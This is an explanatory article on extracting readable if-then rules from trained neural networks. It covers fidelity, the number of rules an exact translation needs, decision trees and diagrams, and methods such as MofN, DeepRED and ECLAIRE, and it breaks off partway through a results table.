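# Scalability of rule extraction for explaining learned models

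## What rule extraction is and the argument against it

Rule extraction turns a trained machine learning model into if-then rules that people can read. The rules either reproduce the model's behaviour exactly or approximate it. The first method dates from 1988, and many others followed in the 1990s, mostly for small neural networks. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that nearly a decade of active research had had less impact than it should have. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 81 distinct methods and found that publications declined after the 1990s and have revived in recent years. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) is a systematic review of the field. Rule extraction has always faced the objection that a large model may need so many rules that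 the list is no easier to understand than the model.

### A model, its weights and its rules

A learned model is a program whose numbers an algorithm adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The best-known kind is the neural network, which consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

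Take an invented loan model with a single unit and four yes/no features. Each "yes" changes the applicant's score by the weight of that feature:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Has a steady job | +3 |
| Owns a home | +2 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | −3 |
| Has another loan | −2 |

The output is "approve" for a score of 2 or more and "refuse" for anything lower. Rosa, an applicant, has a steady job and no missed payments, but she rents her home and is paying off another loan. Her score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is "refuse".

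Anyone can redo that sum, but the weights are still a poor guide to how much each feature matters. A steady job and a home are interchangeable, even though the job has a weight of 3 and the home a weight of 2. Among the 16 possible applicants, giving someone the home instead of the job never changes the output.

Hidden units make a network much harder to understand. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, first cited the number of weights, which was in the hundreds or thousands for a typical network of the time. Hidden units also combine features, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others, and a weight on its own may reveal little. The units don't have to match anything a loan officer would recognise. A concept such as "financially stable" may exist only as a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in other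 patterns. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of weights, and the largest language models now have many billions.

A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output", where each condition is one test, such as "owns a home". A rule set is a collection of rules that together assign outputs to inputs. The loan model has this one:

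- If the applicant has a steady job, owns a home and has missed no payment, approve.
- If the applicant has a steady job, owns a home and has no other loan, approve.
- If the applicant has a steady job, has missed no payment and has no other loan, approve.
- If the applicant owns a home, has missed no payment and has no other loan, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The first rule is correct because the score cannot fall below 3 when its conditions hold. The job adds 3, the home adds 2, and nothing is subtracted for missed payments. The one open feature, another loan, can subtract at most 2. Without the condition about the home, the score could fall to 1 and the rule would fail. Craven applied the same reasoning to a unit with five inputs, which three rules describe exactly. Any network with a finite set of input values and output classes has an exact rule set of this kind, because the number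 of possible inputs is finite. At worst, the rule set has one rule for each combination of input values.

The four approval rules can also be written as one rule: approve if at least three of the four favourable conditions hold. This is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold.

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. Suppose it holds the loan rules, the rule "a car loan counts as another loan", and the facts about Rosa, including "Rosa has a car loan". A program can then derive her refusal in two steps, using the conclusion of the first rule to satisfy a condition of the second. Rules extracted from a network with several layers can form a similar chain, from the inputs through the hidden units to the output.

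Craven's reason for extracting rules from a network, rather than learning them directly from the data, was that on some problems networks predict better than methods that learn rules or trees directly. Rule extraction is an attempt to keep those better predictions and still produce something people can read.

### Fidelity, accuracy and two kinds of explanation

Craven defined rule extraction as producing a description of a trained network that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Fidelity measures this approximation as the share of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same output. The accuracy of the rules or the model is the share of inputs on which its output is correct.

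Suppose a loan officer finds four approval rules too many and uses one shorter rule instead, which approves anyone with a steady job and no missed payment and refuses everyone else. This rule agrees with the model on 13 of the 16 possible applicants, a fidelity of 81%. They disagree about Rosa, whom the short rule would approve, and about two homeowners without other loans, one who lacks a steady job and one who has missed a payment.

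Now suppose the applicants who would repay are exactly those with a steady job and no missed payment. The short rule is then 100% accurate, and the model is 81% accurate. The full rule set has perfect fidelity, so it repeats all three of the model's mistakes. A bank looking for a lending policy should prefer the short rule, but that rule gives the wrong answer about what the current model does with Rosa's application.

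The 81% figure counts each possible applicant once. In practice, researchers measure fidelity on a sample of inputs, so common inputs count more than rare ones. If half of the bank's applicants had Rosa's profile, the same short rule would have a fidelity of at most 50%.

The full rule set is a global explanation, meaning that it describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. Rosa may only want to know why the model gave one output for one input. This is a single-output explanation, which much of the literature calls a local explanation. Hers could be "You rent your home and you have another loan." Those two facts guarantee denial, because even with a steady job and a clean payment record the score cannot exceed 1. Neither fact is superfluous, and changing either one would bring approval. Finding this explanation does not require writing out the four approval rules.

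However, the explanation doesn't help a bank supervisor who wants to know whether the model ever approves people with missed payments. The supervisor can quickly see from the rule set that it does, if those people have a steady job, a home and no other loan. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues account for this dependence on the reader by defining explainability relative to a given audience.

Both aims are old. *The truth is in there* (1997) already distinguished the process behind a specific decision from all the knowledge in a network. Craven noted that people in some fields want explanations of individual cases and don't need a complete description. Nevertheless, of the 81 rule extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 explain the whole network and 3 explain single outputs.

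### Ways to obtain the rules

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the classification the field still uses, which sorts methods by how much they use the network's internals. A decompositional method uses the weights to find rules for each hidden and output unit, then joins them into rules from input to output. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs on queried inputs. Eclectic, or mixed, methods use some internal information but look directly for rules from input to output. For the loan model, a decompositional method would work from the four weights and the threshold of 2, while a pedagogical one could query the network on all 16 applicants. The classification also covers the form of the rules, any special training the network needs, the computation the algorithm requires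 and the quality of the result. Quality includes fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency, meaning whether the rules give the same predictions when the network is retrained. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) describes the classification's purpose as a systematic comparison of techniques. In the older papers, Craven uses "local" for methods that work unit by unit, not for explanations of a single output.

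### Four meanings of "scalable"

Researchers who ask whether rule extraction scales may mean any of four quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The time to extract rules depends on how many candidates a method has to consider. With *n* yes/no features, a rule can require "yes" for a feature, require "no" or leave the feature out, which makes 3ⁿ possible combinations of conditions. That is 81 for the loan model and about 3.5 billion for a model with 20 features. Limiting rules to at most three conditions reduces the 20-feature model's candidates to 9,921. But Craven warned that for some networks the valid rules have more conditions than such a limit allows, so the search will miss them.

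The number and length of the rules are a separate issue from speed, since a fast method can still return an enormous list. Craven observed that methods that describe every hidden unit tend to return more rules for a bigger network, even when the bigger network computes nothing more complicated.

Fidelity also depends on how many rules are allowed. The loan model needs four approval rules for perfect fidelity. The best three rules match it on 15 of the 16 applicants, the best two on 14 and the best one on 13. Refusing everybody, with no approval rules, matches it on 11. On harder problems, Craven wrote, there may be no rule set that is both simple and highly faithful, and none of the earlier methods covered in the thesis gave users a controlled way to trade one for the other.

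Effort for the reader is the hardest of the four to measure, and researchers usually use the size of the rule set as a proxy. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) defines the complexity of an M-of-N rule as its length when written out as plain "and" rules. This length is M × C(N, M), where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. For "at least three of four" this gives 3 × 4 = 12, the total number of conditions in the four approval rules. No M-of-N rule over four conditions scores higher, yet a loan officer can apply the one-line version by counting to three, so the formula doesn't always reflect the reader's effort.

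### The argument for explaining outputs directly

Odense and d'Avila Garcez reported that many researchers had come to see rule extraction from the hidden units of large networks as a dead end, and that other kinds of explanation had grown popular in its place. The case for abandoning rule extraction appears in pieces across the literature. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A rule set that reproduces a capable model has very many rules.
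2. Finding those rules and checking them against the model costs too much.
3. People cannot use a rule set of that size.
4. It is possible to explain one output briefly, correctly and affordably without the rule set.

The conclusion is that one should explain outputs directly and leave the rule set unbuilt.

Early experiments gave some support to premise 1. Craven cited four studies from 1988 to 1995 as evidence that plain "and" rules for a network often form a very large, incomprehensible list. Odense and d'Avila Garcez added that in a network with many hidden layers, the rules form a hierarchy that soon becomes too complex to follow unless every piece is very simple. But they also found that very short rules described some layers well, and Craven's own thesis was that algorithms can extract comprehensible, faithful descriptions even from large networks. Premise 1 is about rules that reproduce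 a network, so it leaves open how well a short approximation would do.

*Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), an overview of systems that combine networks with logic, concluded that combinatorial searches for rules do not cope well with the size of current networks, and that researchers had gradually paid rule extraction less attention as a result. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers, and many involve complex operations even for networks that small. Checking a rule can also take a lot of computation. In a model with 40 yes/no features, a rule with three conditions covers 2³⁷ inputs, about 137 billion, which is far too many to try one by one if each query is slow. Proving the rule from the weights, as with the first loan rule, avoids these trials but gets harder as the number of layers grows.

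Premise 3 is a claim about people, though researchers often infer it from the length of the list. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) described extracted rule sets as often too large and complex for people to understand easily. It proposed using large public knowledge bases, such as Wikidata, in the hope that background knowledge would make the explanations more concise.

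On premise 4, El Mekkaoui and colleagues wrote that attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributed to an output, can be used to interpret single outputs of deep networks with little computation. They cautioned that it may be hard to get a concise account of the whole model from these methods, and that most of them do not show how the important features combine.

If premises 1 and 3 are true, an exact rule set fails as an explanation even when producing it takes no computation. If premise 2 is true, nobody can obtain the rule set, even a readable one. Both arguments also need premise 4, which requires an explanation to be short, easy to compute and complete. "Refused because of your other loan" would be a short and easily computed explanation for Rosa, but it would be incomplete, since an applicant with the same loan, job and payment record who owned a home would be approved.

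## How many rules an exact translation needs

In the strict form of premise 1, the rules must match the model on every possible input. This can take four rules or half a million, and the number depends much less on the size of the network than on the function the model computes and the kinds of conditions and rules allowed.

### Majority, parity and functions of two inputs

Suppose a unit has 21 yes/no inputs and fires when at least 11 of them are on. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, write such a function in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of "and" rules joined by "or". The list has one rule for every way of choosing 11 inputs from the 21, which makes C(21,11) = 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each. No shorter DNF is correct. A rule that covers a case with exactly 11 inputs on must require all 11, because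 otherwise it would still apply with one of them off, when the unit should not fire. Each of the 352,716 such cases therefore needs its own rule. Listing the cases in which the unit stays off takes just as many rules, because it stays off when at least 11 inputs are off. A single M-of-N rule, "fire if at least 11 of the 21 inputs are on", expresses the same function.

Parity needs even more plain rules. A parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of its *n* inputs are on. Switching any single input changes the answer, so a correct rule must include every input and therefore covers just one case. Half of the 2ⁿ cases have the answer "yes", so parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules of *n* conditions each. For 20 inputs, that is 524,288 rules with over ten million conditions in total. No function of *n* yes/no inputs needs more rules, because one can always sort the cases into 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs whose members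 differ only in the first input, and each pair needs at most one rule.

A network can compute the parity of 20 inputs with 21 units. Of its 20 hidden units, the first is on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered hidden units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A network without a hidden layer cannot compute even two-input parity, and Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) recount in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that interest in neural networks first vanished after this was proved.

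At the other extreme, a function that depends on only two of its yes/no inputs never needs more than two rules and an "otherwise", even if the network has a billion weights. Real networks do ignore some inputs. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to distinguish handwritten digits in images of 256 black or white pixels. In one network, many pixels at the right and bottom edges had no effect because no unit was connected to them. A block of pixels nearer the middle also had no effect, even though it was connected. But deciding whether an input matters is NP-hard even for a single unit, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

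### The language of the rules

Parity needs far fewer rules if rules can use each other's conclusions, as in the knowledge base that derived Rosa's refusal. One rule concludes "odd so far" if the first input is on. Each of the other 19 inputs needs two rules. The first says the count becomes odd if it was even and this input is on, and the second says it stays odd if it was odd and this input is off. These 39 rules, each with at most two conditions, replace the list of 524,288 rules.

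Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994) obtained similarly compact rules from trained networks by matching the weights of each unit to the nearest M-of-N rule. In one test problem, the correct answer was "yes" if exactly two of six attributes had a particular value. Expressing this function in plain rules would take 15 rules with six conditions each. The method extracted two M-of-N rules from a network with two hidden units. Together, these rules required at least two but fewer than three of the six conditions to hold, and they classified all 432 test cases correctly.

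For a single unit, Liu and colleagues give a quick test of whether one M-of-N rule is enough. They make all the weights positive by replacing each condition with a negative weight with its opposite and raising the threshold to compensate. In the loan model, "missed a payment" becomes "missed no payment" and "has another loan" becomes "has no other loan". The weights are then 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the threshold rises from 2 to 7. The rule "at least three of four" is correct because the three smallest weights add up to 7, which reaches the threshold, while the two largest add up to only 6.

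Most units fail this test. Units with ten yes/no inputs can compute at least 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) different functions, according to a lower bound that Liu and colleagues cite, but Alexander and Mozer counted only 393,660 M-of-N expressions over ten inputs. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also recognises units that work like a chain of "if, else if" tests on one input at a time, and it splits the remaining units into smaller pieces. The result can be much longer than necessary. One of their example units has seven inputs, but the last is too weak to matter, so the unit is equivalent to "at least three of the first six". The algorithm turned it into a nested expression with 34 conditions. In the worst case the output is exponentially long, which Liu and colleagues consider inevitable for exact rules of this kind.

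Allowing weighted sums as conditions avoids long lists, but then the rule for a unit only restates the unit. Alexander and Mozer raised a similar objection to rules that an earlier method had extracted from a network for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. One rule added up seven counts of DNA patterns, with weights from −3.1 to 5.0, and they warned that people may struggle to interpret such expressions. Their own method produced a single "at least five of" rule for the task. This rule was more readable but not an exact translation, since it was right on 87.6% of test cases, against 94.2% for the network.

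When inputs are numbers, rules that compare each input with a fixed value may be unable to match a model exactly. Suppose a model approves everyone whose income exceeds their debts. On a chart of income against debts, the approved people are all on one side of a slanted line. A rule such as "income above 40,000 and debts below 40,000" covers a rectangle, and no finite number of rectangles exactly fills the area on one side of that line. An exact translation needs a condition that compares income with debts.

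### Neural networks as decision trees

Conditions of that kind allow an exact translation of the many modern networks that use ReLU units (rectified linear units), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the output is a linear formula in the inputs, because the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to build an equivalent decision tree.

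The top of the tree tests whether the first unit's sum is positive, the next level tests the second unit, and so on through the first layer. The results determine how that layer's outputs depend on the inputs, so each test for the second layer also checks a weighted sum of the original inputs. After the last hidden unit, every branch ends in a formula for the output. Each path down the tree is therefore a rule that gives the formula to use when certain units are on and the others are off.

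If the tree has one level per hidden unit, its number of branches doubles with every unit. Aytekin noted that 64 units in the first layer alone give at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion. But many branches can be pruned because no input passes all their tests. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute *x*², and pruning reduced its tree from 16 branches to 5. For example, any number below −1.16 is also below 0.32, so the second test is redundant after the first.

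The pruned tree is an exact translation that a person can read. One of its rules is "if *x* is below −1.16, output −3.67*x* − 3.22". Aytekin could see from the tree that the network had missed the symmetry of the square function, because the boundaries on either side of zero did not match. The outermost formulas are straight lines that continue forever, so the network's error keeps growing for large numbers.

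This example is unusually easy because it has only one input, so each test compares that input with a number. In a network with 30 inputs, a single test can involve 30 weights. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how important each feature is and offer those scores as the explanation.

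The RENTT algorithm builds only the branches that training examples reach, so the tree can't have more final branches than there are training examples. Extrapolating from smaller networks, its developers estimated that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden units. An earlier exact method would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT's tree is exact where it has branches, but a new input may produce a combination of active units that no training example produced. RENTT can add the missing branch, but until then the tree has no output for that input.

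### How many branches trained networks use

Each on/off pattern that some input can produce corresponds to a region of the input space where the network follows one linear formula. The number of regions is therefore the number of branches left after pruning the impossible ones. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a 2014 result by Montúfar and colleagues, who used specially chosen weights to construct networks in which the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

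Ordinary training produces far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimated that a network with *N* hidden units and *d* inputs starts training with about N^d / d! regions, provided *N* is much larger than *d*. For 96 hidden units and two inputs this is 96²/2 = 4,608, while 96 units have 2⁹⁶ conceivable on/off patterns, about 8 × 10²⁸. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task on which extra regions should help, the number of regions rose only to a small multiple of its initial value.

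The number of linear pieces along a straight line through the input space is also far below its theoretical limit in trained networks. Qi, Wei and colleagues proved an upper limit in *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), which is 33³ = 35,937 pieces for three layers of 32 ReLU units. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of this shape on images of digits and found roughly 96 pieces. Networks with random weights also stay far below the maximum. The highest count in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) was 1,852 regions, for a network whose 50 hidden units allow about 10¹⁵ conceivable activation patterns.

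A low region count can also be a sign that training failed. Qi and colleagues gave small networks more and more randomly labelled points and found that the number of regions could fall sharply. In the hardest cases, the networks often failed to separate the two classes. Hanin and Rolnick's networks also failed when they had too much to memorise.

These findings weaken premise 1 only for networks with few inputs, because the number of inputs is the exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula. With 96 hidden units and ten inputs, the formula gives about 18 trillion regions. If there are more inputs than hidden units, their proven upper limit is no better than 2 to the power of the number of units. Because a standard digit image has 784 pixels, they counted regions only along lines and flat slices. The regions are "surprisingly few" compared with the maximum, but there can still be far too many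 to list.

Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the average region has at most 2*d* faces, where *d* is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. Each face adds one condition to the region's rule, so a network with 20 inputs needs at most 40 conditions per rule on average, though each condition involves a weighted sum of the inputs. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more faces than empty ones, so the rules for realistic inputs tend to be longer.

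The number of regions can overstate how many rules a function needs. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a network with seven on/off patterns but only three different formulas. If the network only has to choose between "approve" and "refuse", one rule may cover many neighbouring regions with the same answer. The paper also proves that counting regions exactly is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one region. So for a large network, it is usually impractical to find out in advance how long the exact list would be.

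### Decision diagrams

A tree repeats a subtree everywhere it is needed, while a decision diagram stores it once and lets several branches lead to it. In an ordered binary decision diagram, each node tests one yes/no input, and the inputs come in the same order on every path. A reader starts at the top node and follows the "yes" or "no" arrow at each test until reaching the final answer.

For "at least 11 of 21", the diagram only has to track how many inputs so far were on and how many were off, not their order. The result is certain once either total reaches 11. Before then, each total can be anything from 0 to 10, so the diagram needs 11 × 11 = 121 nodes. Parity needs even less information, because the diagram only has to track whether the number of on inputs so far is odd or even.

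| Function | Plain rules | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model (at least 3 of 4) | 4 | 6 |
| At least 11 of 21 | 352,716 | 121 |
| Parity of 20 inputs | 524,288 | 39 |

Units with less regular weights may need much larger diagrams. Shi and colleagues give an upper bound that grows like 2^(n/2) for a unit with *n* yes/no inputs. If the weights are whole numbers, the size is at most proportional to *n* times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Rounding the weights therefore keeps the diagram small. They tried this on single units that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 from 256 pixels. With two digits of precision, the units were still 98.6% accurate. Each further digit made the diagrams much larger, and at five digits the computer ran out of memory in all ten attempts. A diagram made this way exactly translates the rounded unit, which may classify some images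 differently from the original.

To translate a whole network, Shi and colleagues converted each unit into a logical circuit, connected the circuits, and compiled the result into a sentential decision diagram. This type is more general than an ordered decision diagram and can be exponentially smaller. Their network for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1 was 98.74% accurate. Its diagram had 5,900 nodes and gave the network's exact output for all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. They also trained two networks with the same layout to distinguish 1 from 2, starting from different random weights. One network's diagram had 1,298 nodes and the other's had 203.

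So premise 1 is false for some networks if the translation can be a diagram. But these networks were tiny by modern standards, with two layers of small image filters and a single output unit. Shi and colleagues had also replaced the smooth units used in training with on/off units, because the method requires them.

### Reading a compact diagram

Shi and colleagues got a useful global explanation by having programs query the diagrams, so nobody had to read 5,900 nodes. One query computed how many pixels must change before the network's answer flips. Averaged over all possible images, the two networks for 1 and 2 needed 11.77 and 3.62 changes, even though their accuracies were similar, at 98.18% and 96.93%. Other queries mapped how each pixel affected the choice between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned the conceptual difference between the two digits, only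 which pixels best separated the training images.

A person can check one rule in a list without looking at the others, but a node in a diagram only makes sense together with everything below it. The sharing that makes the diagram small also means that many different cases pass through the same node. The 121-node diagram is easy to follow for someone who knows that each node stands for a score, but the diagram doesn't include that information, so other readers would have to work out the pattern from the arrows. The nodes of a diagram compiled from a trained network may not have any simple meaning, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether people could follow theirs.

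## Extracting rules from a network's internal units

Most decompositional methods approximate the network rather than translate it exactly. If the hidden units split a complicated function into simple parts, each part may need only a few rules. The length of the final list depends largely on how the method combines the rules for separate units or layers.

### Searching the weights of each unit

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) compared two ways of finding rules for a single unit. The older approach, which they called SUBSET, looks for sets of incoming links that are enough to switch the unit on, whatever the other links carry. Saito and Nakano (1988) and Fu (1991) had published methods of this type. These methods treat every unit as fully on or fully off, so a link carries either its whole weight or nothing.

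SUBSET starts with the positive weights and looks for sets that reach the unit's threshold, which the literature calls its bias. In the loan model, a steady job (+3) and a home (+2) each reach the threshold of 2 alone, and together they add up to 5. For each of these three sets, the algorithm then looks for the smallest sets of negative weights that would bring the score back below 2:

- A steady job alone leaves 1 point to spare. Either a missed payment (−3) or another loan (−2) would bring refusal, so the rule must exclude both.
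- A home alone leaves nothing to spare, so its rule must also exclude both.
- A job and a home together leave 3 points to spare. Only a missed payment and another loan together would bring refusal, so the applicant must avoid at least one of them. This gives two plain rules.

The result is the same four approval rules as before.

The search is easy with four links, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional link, reaching about a trillion for a unit with 40. Researchers limit the search to make it manageable. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik warned that this approach could "drown researchers in a sea of rules". Other methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed try only combinations of conditions that occur in the data, or restrict the weights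 during training so that fewer links matter.

Towell and Shavlik limited the number of sets instead of the length of the rules. If SUBSET keeps at most *p* positive sets for a unit and *q* negative sets for each positive set, it returns at most *p*(1 + *q*) rules for that unit.

They tested it on two problems in molecular biology: recognising promoters and finding splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's message. For each problem, they translated rules from the biological literature into a network, so that every hidden unit began with a known meaning, and then trained the network on examples. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions.

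These counts understate how many rules SUBSET needs. Towell and Shavlik chose the limits to get about 300 rules per problem, and they noted that a more accurate copy of the network would generally take many more. Even when SUBSET extracted over 300 rules, its rules were significantly less accurate than the networks on new examples.

### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often spelled out M-of-N rules. Their own method, MofN, looks for such rules directly:

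1. For each unit, group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the unit switches on, and groups that make no difference on any training example.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write one rule for each unit from the remaining weights and the threshold.
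6. Where possible, replace the weighted sums with simpler rules.

In one example, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. Its threshold is between 10.5 and 12.2. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong links give 12.2. The weak links therefore never affect the outcome, and the rule becomes "at least two of the three strong links".

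If several groups remain, the last step can turn one weighted rule into several. Suppose a unit switches on when 5.1 times the number of active inputs in a group of four, plus 3.5 times the number in a group of three, is more than 10. The unit then switches on if at least two of the four are active, if at least one of the four and at least two of the three are active, or if all of the three are active. If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN keeps the weighted sum.

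Working with groups makes the search much faster. MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, so doubling the links multiplies the time by about eight, whereas a single extra link can double the running time of SUBSET.

MofN also returned far fewer rules. It extracted nine from a promoter network trained on all the examples: one for the promoter as a whole and four for each of two binding sites. In the main experiments, its rule sets had fewer rules than the biologists' original sets (14 for promoters and 21 for splice junctions) but about as many conditions. MofN's rules were as accurate as the networks on new examples. They matched the networks' output on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET's rules. Both methods' rules matched the networks much less often on examples the networks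 got wrong.

The published rule counts make MofN's rule sets look somewhat simpler than they are, because they leave out the extra rules that the last step can create. Five of the nine promoter rules still contain weighted sums. Towell and Shavlik called the nine rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. They thought that a single SUBSET rule was often clearer than a single MofN rule, but that MofN's rule sets were usually easier to understand as a whole. The extracted rules also showed that the network had learned to disregard the original rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which suggested that those parts of the sequence mattered less than biologists had supposed.

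The two DNA problems suited the method. A promoter works if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is naturally an M-of-N rule. MofN also needs a network whose units start with known meanings and keep them during training. When Towell and Shavlik corrupted the starting rules for an artificial problem in 15 ways, seven of the resulting networks could not learn their training examples.

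### Joining rules across layers

Towell and Shavlik could present their rules as a chain because each hidden unit had a name that a biologist would understand. Hidden units in an ordinary deep network have no such names, so a method must restate its rules in terms of the inputs to make them readable.

In *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke developed DeepRED, an algorithm for extracting rules from hidden units, and knew of no earlier one that had been explicitly tested on networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED first runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every hidden unit. It then learns a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer, using conditions such as "unit 3 is above 0.5". For each condition, it learns another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds, and it repeats this down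 to the inputs. DeepRED discards units that appear in none of the trees.

The number of rules can multiply when DeepRED merges these trees. Suppose a rule for the output has three conditions on hidden units, and ten rules on the layer below describe each condition. Each way to satisfy one condition can combine with every way to satisfy the others, so the single rule becomes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. If each of these has six conditions, and each condition has ten rules on the next layer down, the total is 1,000 × 10⁶, or one billion. DeepRED deletes redundant conditions and rules that contradict themselves, for example by requiring a value to be both above 5 and below 3, but only after each merge has created them.

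Zilke ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, and 65 runs (46%) exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Every run that ran out of memory did so during merging. The most difficult network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits, had only 15 hidden units, but just 4 of its 21 runs succeeded. In one failed run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, but time ran out while their fidelity was being measured.

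One successful run on the same network produced rules with 120,426 conditions in total and a fidelity of 94%. Zilke also trained a decision tree directly on the network's outputs, without using its hidden units, and the rules from that tree had about the same fidelity with eight conditions. The network's behaviour therefore did not require such a long list, which resulted from DeepRED's merging.

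DeepRED did much better on the parity of eight inputs. Using only 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted 128 rules with eight conditions each, the fewest that plain rules allow, and they matched the network on every test example. The tree trained on the network's outputs never did better than guessing. The network first computes the parity of each pair of inputs and then combines the results, so DeepRED's examples only need to include the four combinations of each pair, not every combination of all eight inputs. This was close to an ideal case, because Zilke had set the network's weights by hand to work this way.

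On one of two trained networks with five inputs, DeepRED matched 93% of the outputs with four rules and 12 conditions, while a comparable direct tree needed 35 rules and 265 conditions to match 92%. On the other network, the direct tree produced much better rules than DeepRED.

A later method, REM-D, saves memory by merging rules as soon as it extracts them, and it learns the trees with the newer C5.0 algorithm. REM-D still multiplies the alternatives, which also makes the number of merged rules unpredictable. If slightly different training data lead to 12 rules for each of the three conditions instead of 10, the merged list grows from 1,000 rules to 1,728.

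### Replacing whole rules at once

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this multiplication with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. It then takes each rule, labels every training example by whether it satisfies all the rule's conditions together, and learns new rules that predict that label directly from the inputs. The new rules replace the original one.

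In the example with three conditions, ECLAIRE learns a single set of rules for when all three hold together. If that set has ten rules, the result is ten rules instead of 1,000. A second output rule with ten replacements brings the total to 20, because the counts are added rather than multiplied. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all hidden layers and resolves disagreements by vote. The ten rules may not describe the three conditions well, since the tree learner only approximates them from examples. But ECLAIRE makes two successive approximations regardless of the network's depth, while DeepRED and REM-D add another for every layer, and the errors can accumulate.

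With C5.0 as the tree learner, ECLAIRE's running time is O(*dN*³*m*), where *d* is the number of hidden layers, *N* is the number of training examples and *m* is the largest number of values in any layer, including the inputs. Learning one tree takes time proportional to *N*²*m*. A tree has at most one leaf per training example, so each layer has at most *N* rules to replace, and each replacement needs one more tree. This gives *N* × *N*²*m* for each of the *d* layers.

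Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the bound, while doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. This weakens premise 2 for finding rules, because the computation required no longer grows exponentially with depth. The result may still be hard to read because, by the same reasoning, a layer can produce up to *N* rules for each of its *N* replacements, or *N*² in total.

### ECLAIRE's results on six tasks

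Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D (a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0) and with a C5.0 tree trained only on the network's answers. The last is a simple pedagogical method that, unlike more elaborate ones such as TREPAN, does not choose new inputs to query. All the methods ran on a laptop with a six-hour limit. The table gives the number of rules, averaged over five splits of the data, with the fidelity in brackets. Each method's results come from the settings that did best on the test data.

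| Task | Tree trained on the network's answers | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 (53.0%) | 9,150 (88.1%) | 3,337 (88.2%) | 87 (91.4%) |
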